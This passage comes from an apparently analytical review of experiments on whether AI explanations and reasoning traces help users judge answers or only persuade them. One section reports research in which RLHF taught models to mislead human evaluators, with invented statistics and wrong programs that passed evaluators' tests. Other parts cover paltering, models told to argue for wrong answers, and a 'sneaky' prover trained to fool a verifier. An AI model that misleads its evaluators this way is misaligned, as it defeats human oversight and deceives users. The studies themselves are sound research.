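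*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to an app. Thirty people in Germany, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and preferred something else as long as it didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanation. Ten saw an empty one; these participants were told that they would get the best result with the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Ten saw a real one, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

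Four people in each of the groups given an empty or a real explanation chose the salad, and nobody in the group without an explanation did. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. But the groups were tiny. If the empty explanation had no effect, the four people who chose the salad, among the twenty given either an empty explanation or none, would all land in the same group about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also had some content, because it promised the best result, and both participants who chose the salad and participants who didn't said they had weighed this promise. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake either, since the mother's instructions left room for it.

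*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several other experiments with mixed results. In one, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they reduced uncertainty and increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by its own team, in which people learned to solve chess puzzles with an AI assistant. Those who received usable explanations did significantly better on tests than those who received empty ones, so the content mattered for learning.

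Bad explanations can even make people trust an AI less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people saw an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to a human or did not. Those who saw the weak explanations underestimated the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), participants judged whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI less often than those who received none. Defenders of the view can reply that readers easily notice when an explanation conflicts with what they can see or hear. But defenders who say this concede a lot, because they accept that content matters whenever readers know enough to judge it.

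In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers and judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written explanation. In one task, the models estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying data alone and 39.2% with an explanation as well, a difference well within chance. From a comparison with empty explanations, the researchers conclude that the presence of text, whatever its content, made the models report more confidence. This is suggestive, but a language model's confidence may not rise for the same reasons as a person's.

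### How training can make errors convincing

Language models may be especially persuasive because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Raters can't always tell whether an answer is right. If they approve of wrong answers that look right, the easiest way for the first model to improve its score may be to make errors harder to spot.

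*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of seven billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The evaluators were 35 people for the reading questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with programming experience for the programs. They had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

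The experiment used two kinds of rating for the reading questions, one from people who had judged arguments about such questions (the "specific" ratings below) and one from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For code, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluation errors, before → after | Rise in approval |
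|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. With the specific ratings, evaluators made errors 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, more often than if they had guessed at random.

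Assuming the model's accuracy stayed the same, the table also shows which outputs gained the extra approval. Each additional wrong output that evaluators accept adds one approval and one error, while each additional right output adds one approval and removes one error. Per hundred outputs, the additional wrong ones are therefore half the sum of the two rises, and the additional right ones are half the difference. For programs, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong programs per hundred and no more right ones. They accepted about eight more wrong answers and one more right one with the Chatbot Arena ratings, and about eleven more wrong answers and five fewer right ones with the specific ratings.

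This is worse than a lower acceptance threshold, which would also have raised the acceptance of right outputs. The training moved the bell curve for wrong outputs towards the one for right outputs. If *H* stays the same while *F* rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as roughly happened for programs, d' falls by about 0.48. The training probably increased acceptance of wrong answers more because the right ones already looked right.

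The outputs show how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes starting with one option and ending by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could now pass all of those tests.

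Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs after the training (558 seconds instead of 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of predicted human approval, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaw lies in what the ratings reward. The result therefore implies less about newer systems such as R1, which DeepSeek trained largely on questions whose answers software can check.

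The experiment's models were also weak even for 2024, and evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. The experiment compared two versions of a model, and every reading answer came with an argument, so it doesn't show how evaluators would have judged the answers without the arguments.

Two later papers study the same problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test where the model advised shoppers, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). These figures measure the text and its evaluators' satisfaction, not how many false claims readers accepted. *RLHS* (2025) tries to remove the cause by having raters judge advice after seeing its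 simulated consequences. According to the paper, models trained this way outperformed ordinary RLHF models on every measure, including in areas outside their training.

Models can also argue for wrong answers because someone asks them to. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models to convince an audience of the second-best answer to 500 common-sense questions. For example, GPT-3.5 defended "trouble" instead of "control" as what the government sometimes has too much of. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models, because the ratings before any explanation differed by up to 0.78 between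 the three groups, more than any explanation added. The experiment also didn't test explanations for right answers, which might have raised ratings as much or more.

### What the view predicts

In its simplest form, the view predicts that stated reasoning lowers c and leaves d' unchanged, as with the persuaded user in the earlier table. If the reasoning increases the appeal of wrong answers more than right ones, as irrelevant neuroscience did, d' should fall. A rise in d' would count against both versions. Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and justifications "persuasive but not informative", although their participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly with traces and 53.8% without.

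The view also predicts that empty reasons should persuade about as well as real ones. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers use an empty explanation as a baseline, as medical trials use a placebo. If real reasoning raises acceptance no more than an empty explanation of the same length, its content has probably had little effect. If it leads readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the empty explanation does, they must be getting something from its content.

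## The view that it depends on whether the reader can check

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but a reader who has forgotten calculus can't check R1's integral. Perhaps whether reasoning informs readers or just persuades them depends on how much time, effort and knowledge they need to test it. On this view, readers can use the reasoning to catch errors if testing it is easier than solving the problem unaided. Otherwise they rely on how the reasoning looks or what they think of the AI, and it only persuades them.

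### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper counts an explanation as successful when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Persuasion alone can't meet this standard, because people who simply defer to an AI do no better than the AI.

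Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through and draws it. Someone who sees only the report has to solve the maze to check it, while someone who sees the path can trace it and notice if it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know of many problems whose solutions can take an extremely long time to find but are quick to check. However, while a valid path proves that there is a way through the maze, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none, so a reader who rejects it still has to solve the maze.

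When people can verify an AI's answers, even an inaccurate AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts pictures into a thousand classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always show whether its answer is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's right answers and classify the other 90% of the pictures herself, raising her accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

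Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let the reader check the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task, to find that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. For some questions, no explanation would let the reader check the answer. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can show which facts it gave most weight, but nothing in the file can establish what the defendant will do.

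Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. V3's justification of the integral meets their standard for anyone who can follow the algebra, even though it is not faithful. A printout of all the weights in a large model would be faithful but useless for checking an answer.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they judge that the explanations did not allow it. The combination failed to do better in 21 of those. In the remaining three it did better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld rated the explanations themselves when the results were already public. Two of the five successes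 were interactive, so people got more than a fixed explanation.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea with real mazes. They treat overreliance as an often unconscious choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. They suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is no easier than guessing the total from a photograph.

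Online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path, or the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

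The table gives the estimated difference in overreliance between pairs of conditions. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path, highlighted path | easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No path, highlighted path | medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No path, highlighted path | hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
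| Written path, highlighted path | medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path, highlighted path | hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents | hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These numbers appear to be log-odds, a scale on which each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If so, the highlighted path in a hard maze cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to just over a sixth. It made no clear difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit quickly without it. The researchers had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too, but the result there was inconclusive.

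The comparison between highlighted and written paths is the most informative, because both contain the same steps and differ only in how hard they are to follow. People who got the written path accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who got no path. This supports the claim that the effort of checking matters. It doesn't support the other half of the view, that reasoning persuades readers who can't easily check it, since the written path didn't make people accept more wrong suggestions. But the written path was only a list of directions, and a fluent paragraph might have had more effect.

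In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently don't follow an AI they know to be wrong. But an AI that could mark its own error in blue could also avoid giving the wrong answer.

People also relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent, as the cost-benefit account predicts. In the last experiment, participants chose between mazes that came with only a suggestion and paid 100 credits, and mazes that also came with a path but paid less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much people would give up for the path. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

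The mazes were unusually easy to check, because every wrong suggestion came with an error that people could see without special knowledge. A language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer in which no step looks wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence, together with its two likeliest answers and a brief explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Explanations that let people check the answers should have helped in both cases. But nobody saw the two answers without the explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the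 explanations from that of the answers.

### When checking is worth the effort

The cost-benefit account implies a simple rule. A reader should check an answer when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > checking cost.

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reader who checks catches 80% of the errors, each error she accepts costs her 50, and each check costs her 3. Checking is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4, so it pays. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth 2 and doesn't pay. The break-even point is an error rate of 3 / (0.80 × 50) = 7.5%. (The rule ignores right answers that she might reject by mistake.)

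Readers reasonably check a more reliable system less, so the errors it still makes get through. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in a thousand answers, and its reader checks every answer, catches 80 of the errors and accepts 20. A second system makes only 50 errors in a thousand answers, but its reader checks nothing and accepts all 50, more than twice as many as the first reader.

She is still better off. Her 50 errors cost 2,500, while checking every answer would have cost 3,500 (3,000 for the checks and 500 for the ten errors she missed). The total for the reader of the less reliable system is 4,000. Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld judge reliance by who is more likely to be right, so they would call hers appropriate. This is less reassuring when somebody else bears the loss. If checking takes a doctor's own time but her patient suffers from the error, she may check less than the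 patient would want.

Stated reasoning can change this calculation. If it reduces the effort of checking from 3 to 1, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 2.5%, and the second reader catches 40 of her 50 errors. But reasoning that merely sounds competent can make her underestimate the chance of error. A reader who believes the first system is wrong 5% of the time will skip checks that would have been worth making. Persuasive reasoning can therefore harm even readers who are able to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that devices that make readers think first reduce overreliance because simply accepting an answer then takes more effort.

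### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers can also try to train models to give reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning *legible* if it is clear and easy to check. They found that training a model only to reach right answers can make its reasoning less legible. When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems, its solutions grew longer, began to include several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

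Their remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a *verifier* about a thousandth of its size. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. The prover then earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with right solutions when its role is helpful and with wrong ones when its role is sneaky. In the next round, a new verifier learns from the earlier solutions, including wrong ones that the previous verifier accepted, and a new prover trains against it. Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right, and the verifier would accept all its solutions and reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind, even one trained to mislead it. Unlike the RLHF that Wen and colleagues studied, this training doesn't reward the helpful prover for convincing but wrong solutions.

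The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no paper or calculator. They collected almost 16,000 judgments of a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Judges became slower and less accurate when the model had trained only for right answers. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

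With the helpful prover, judges became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although it solved many more problems than that model did. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

The sneaky prover's errors seemed to become harder for people to spot, which suggests that the same method can produce misleading reasoning. The evidence is from a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers call it potentially flawed because the judges may have learned or become tired. Some of the late errors were also not very subtle. One solution that the verifier rated highly counted 14 days from 1 November to 28 February.

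The problems were easy enough that most adults could probably solve them with more time, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers who lack the necessary knowledge. In the game itself, when the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote paragraphs of meaningless definitions. Kirchner and colleagues think a verifier may be too weak to check some solutions, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause.

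*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* takes up their suggestion for avoiding the tax. One model trains only to solve problems, and a second, the "translator", then learns to turn its solutions into a form that less capable systems can check. The reader would get a justification that a different model wrote afterwards, like V3's. Fok and Weld would not object, provided the translation leaves the solver's errors visible.

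### What would refute the view

The view can seem to fit any result. If an explanation helps, its defenders can say that people could check it. If it doesn't, they can say that checking was too hard or the task too easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that their result for medium mazes was inconclusive because the mazes may not have been hard enough. Fok and Weld class explanations for law-admission-test questions as impossible to verify. But Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that a language model's explanations helped people with such questions, though not with visual puzzles.

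To test the view fairly, researchers would have to measure how much effort checking takes before they know how the reasoning affects acceptance. They could time one group solving the problems unaided and a second group looking for errors in the reasoning. A third group would then judge the answers as ordinary users do. The view would be wrong about what readers do with reasoning they can check if the second group found the errors quickly and reliably, the third group had enough at stake to make checking worthwhile, and the reasoning still didn't raise the third group's d'.

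The view would also be less plausible if d' rose just as much with reasoning that the second group could not check. Readers would then be learning something without checking, perhaps from signs of hesitation such as R1's "But wait". The cost-benefit account would fail if readers checked a system just as often after learning that it made far fewer errors, even if the effort of checking mattered in other ways.

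Fok and Weld propose a test in which an AI says which of three exits from a maze has the shortest path from the start. They predict that drawing only the path to that exit won't help the person and the AI together do better than either alone, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will. The second prediction is doubtful by their own standard, because the person can compare the lengths of the three paths but would still have to trust the AI that there is no shorter path to any exit.

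## Does reasoning change which answers people accept, or only how many?

The most direct test of what stated reasoning does is to show some people an AI's answers with reasons and others the same answers without, then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. Three recent experiments did this with reasoning written by language models. Research on simpler systems had suggested that reasons would lead people to follow the AI more often but not to decide any better.

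### Explanations before chatbots

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in the evidence for explanations. It lists eight earlier studies in which explanations made people more accurate, but in all eight the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In the hotel-review task, for example, people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time, but they would have been right 87% of the time if they had accepted all its answers.

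Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw reasons, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two supporting the recommended option for the law school questions. The researchers supplied these sentences even when the recommended option was wrong.

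On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw its reasons reached 88%. The AI's help also raised accuracy in the other two tasks, and showing reasons as well as the confidence score again did not raise it significantly further.

These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception: the reasons improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. People easily recognised most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants who had seen a few of them learned to rely on the AI less.

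The researchers also tried giving reasons for the two most likely answers. In a pilot, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than when they saw reasons for only one answer, but the reasons were less helpful when the AI was right. A third version gave reasons for both answers only when the AI had low confidence. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve.

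*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people helped by an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. The paper suggests that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide work between people and AI.

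Reasons can have an effect even when a study finds no change in overall performance, as the beer reviews illustrate. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and reading for the review. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without explanations did (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none).

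We can't tell from that finding whether explanations inform people or just persuade them, because deferring to a better AI also produces such gains. The finding is also exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. People with an AI's help still did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### Facts that most people get wrong

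In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) counted right and wrong answers separately. They asked 308 American adults questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw a response from an invented AI called Theta before giving their own answer. They could not search the internet, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

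Each participant answered eight questions, and Theta was wrong on four of them. Its responses came with or without a justification, and with or without three clickable links to sources. The researchers generated the justifications by giving ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asking why that answer was correct.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Kim and colleagues report the percentages. The last two columns, d' (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold), are calculated from those percentages.

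| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With justification | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. This happened because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues first tried 32 questions on 50 people without any AI and kept the 12 that fewer than half of them got right, which is worse than chance. On questions like these, the wrong answer tends to be the one that sounds plausible, so an AI that gives it is agreeing with what the reader already thinks. The d' of any one row is therefore weak evidence about readers in general, and the differences between rows matter more.

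Justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points, to 78.2%, and of wrong answers by 4.6 points, to 82.8%. Participants' threshold for accepting an answer clearly fell, so the justifications persuaded them. The justifications may also have helped participants slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only lowered the threshold, the same rise in acceptance of right answers would have come with acceptance of about 87% of the wrong ones. But d', which measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.17, which is only about as large as the standard error of that rise, so the improvement could easily be chance.

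Participants' ratings also suggest that the justifications did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Justifications raised their confidence in their own answers in both cases. With a justification, 28% wanted to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Without a justification or links, 71% wanted to ask one about a right answer and 65% about a wrong one.

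### Clickable sources

Links, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, compared with a bare answer. The rise in d' is about three times its standard error, and in Kim and colleagues' own analysis the effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). This fits the view that reasons help users judge answers, if a link counts as a reason.

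Adding a justification to the links removed some of this benefit. Acceptance of right answers rose by another 6.5 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. People were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d') as with links alone, but their threshold for accepting an answer was lower. Even so, at these rates, people would judge more answers correctly with both than with links alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would judge about 74 answers in 100 correctly with both and about 69 with links alone.

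Participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the responses that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants opened none. Those who clicked accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.57. When people saw links and ignored them, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. Part of this difference may be because careful people click more.

People who opened a link still accepted wrong answers 63% of the time. The linked pages were real, relevant and, as far as the researchers could tell, mostly accurate. Links in ordinary use are often worse, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines frequently made statements that their sources did not support. Several participants wrote that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. Bad links might therefore persuade people much as empty explanations sometimes do,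 but the experiment didn't include any bad links.

In an earlier part of the same work, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and were free to ask it for sources. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people accepted it nine of those times. They then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong, but in 44 of 47 cases they ended with the same answer. Over both rounds, people got the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked a source.

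### Justifications that contradict themselves

Three of ChatGPT's 12 justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. The argument that reasoning helps users because it is easy to check depends on visible errors being more common in reasoning for wrong answers, as they were in this small set.

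Participants accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the justification was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself (p = 0.002). Nineteen participants cited contradictions as a reason for disagreeing with Theta. So some people did use the content of the reasoning, although participants still accepted most wrong answers whose justifications were incompatible with them.

However, the comparison is flawed because the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred by accident on three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable anyway. People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came without any justification, averaged over responses with and without links. That is close to the 69.7% they accepted with self-contradictory justifications, so those justifications may simply have failed to persuade them.

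### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

The justifications in Kim's experiment were a paragraph long, and ChatGPT wrote them on request. In the experiment with the integral, Palod and colleagues also tested reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations, with about 25 people in each group. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages again come from the researchers, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

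| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helps people tell right from wrong. Their figures don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted almost 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and their d' was slightly higher than with the two-sided explanation. (Another table in the paper gives percentages that differ by a point or so, but they lead to nearly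 the same d'.)

Two other claims in the paper conflict with its tables. The researchers say that only people who saw the two-sided explanation both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw no reasons. People who saw the summary also did both, though only slightly. The researchers also write that traces and justifications "significantly increased false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their table, false trust is highest with no reasons (47.3%) and lower with a justification (43.9%) or a trace (41.9%). In a footnote, they attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge, but that was the same for every group.

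The paper's claim that traces and justifications are persuasive is better supported, since both lowered the threshold by more than 0.2. The justification also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But the figures contradict the paper's claim that this reasoning is "not informative".

Still, the experiment is too small to show that traces do inform people. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. If we treat these as independent, the rise in d' from 0.16 to 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.26, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a slight fall to a rise of 0.9. The main advantage of the two-sided explanation, a 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted, is also uncertain because it is about as large as its standard error. The paper's results section reports no significance tests. An experiment would need at least three times as many people per group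 to have a good chance of detecting a real rise in d' of this size.

If the figures are right, traces and two-sided explanations help people about equally to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people accept more answers with traces. Which is better then depends on how often the AI is right. When it is right half the time, as it was here, people judge 60.4% of answers correctly with either. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same rates of accepting right and wrong answers would give about 72 correct judgments in 100 with traces and 66 with two-sided explanations. A user would prefer two-sided explanations for such an AI only if accepting a wrong answer were more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

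The integral example suggests why a two-sided explanation might lower acceptance of right answers compared with a plain justification. When DeepSeek V3 had to argue against R1's correct answer, it listed mistakes someone could have made, such as misapplying the symmetry rule or getting the wrong sign in the integration by parts, but R1 had made none of them. A reader who can't do the calculus can't tell such imaginary objections from real ones, except perhaps by how specific they are.

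It's also unclear what readers could have learned from the traces. Participants said the reasoning helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of responses for traces, the lowest rate, and 83% for justifications, the highest, even though V3 wrote the justifications afterwards. People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 36% of the others. They trusted the traces they liked too much, since the paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with those traces were wrong. But the figures also imply that about 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, so disliking a trace may have been a weak sign that something had gone wrong in it.

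### Predictions that no reader can check

A good enough argument can prove the answer to an exam question, but many decisions in which people use AI are predictions, where even a sensible argument can turn out wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied two such tasks with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half used a short list of facts, such as hours of study and number of absences, to predict whether a student would pass a class. The other half predicted whether a person earned more than about $108,000 a year.

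Participants made 20 decisions each and learned after every one whether they had been right. For each decision, they saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral explanation, one in a persuasive style, or one that GPT-4o had been told to write in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One explanation of this last kind described a 28-year-old manager wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph".

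The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect reliance (p = 0.03). Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanation and less with the propaganda, although the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more when the text was more persuasive. They think participants may have found the propaganda unconvincing.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more often would normally make people more accurate. If an explanation raises acceptance of right predictions by 6 points, accuracy stays the same only if acceptance of wrong ones rises by 14 points, because there are 7 right predictions for every 3 wrong ones. Unchanged average accuracy is therefore some evidence that people also followed the AI more often when it was wrong, although a small improvement could have gone undetected.

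Marusich and colleagues examined this in an unplanned, exploratory analysis. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some idea of when to doubt it. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. This suggests that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones (a lower d').

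People who read the most persuasive texts also took much longer to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared on the screen. They seemed less likely to beat the AI as well. About 30% of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw only its prediction, and about 31% were with the neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% with the persuasive style and 24% with the propaganda. These differences are not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence on their own.

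An explanation in this experiment was unlikely to help anyone spot a mistake, because it repeated facts that participants could already see in a table and presented them as support for one prediction. When a student with good habits failed the class anyway, the explanation still contained no false statements. The result fits Fok and Weld's account of verification, which implies that explanations of such predictions can't let people check them. It also fits the view that reasons persuade, because people followed the explanation more often even though they couldn't test it.

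### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In all three experiments, people accepted more of the AI's answers overall when they saw a one-sided argument for them. The increase was about 8 percentage points for Kim's justifications and 9 for Palod's. Traces raised acceptance by about 7 points, but the short summaries had almost no effect. With the two-sided explanation, people accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same as with no reasons.

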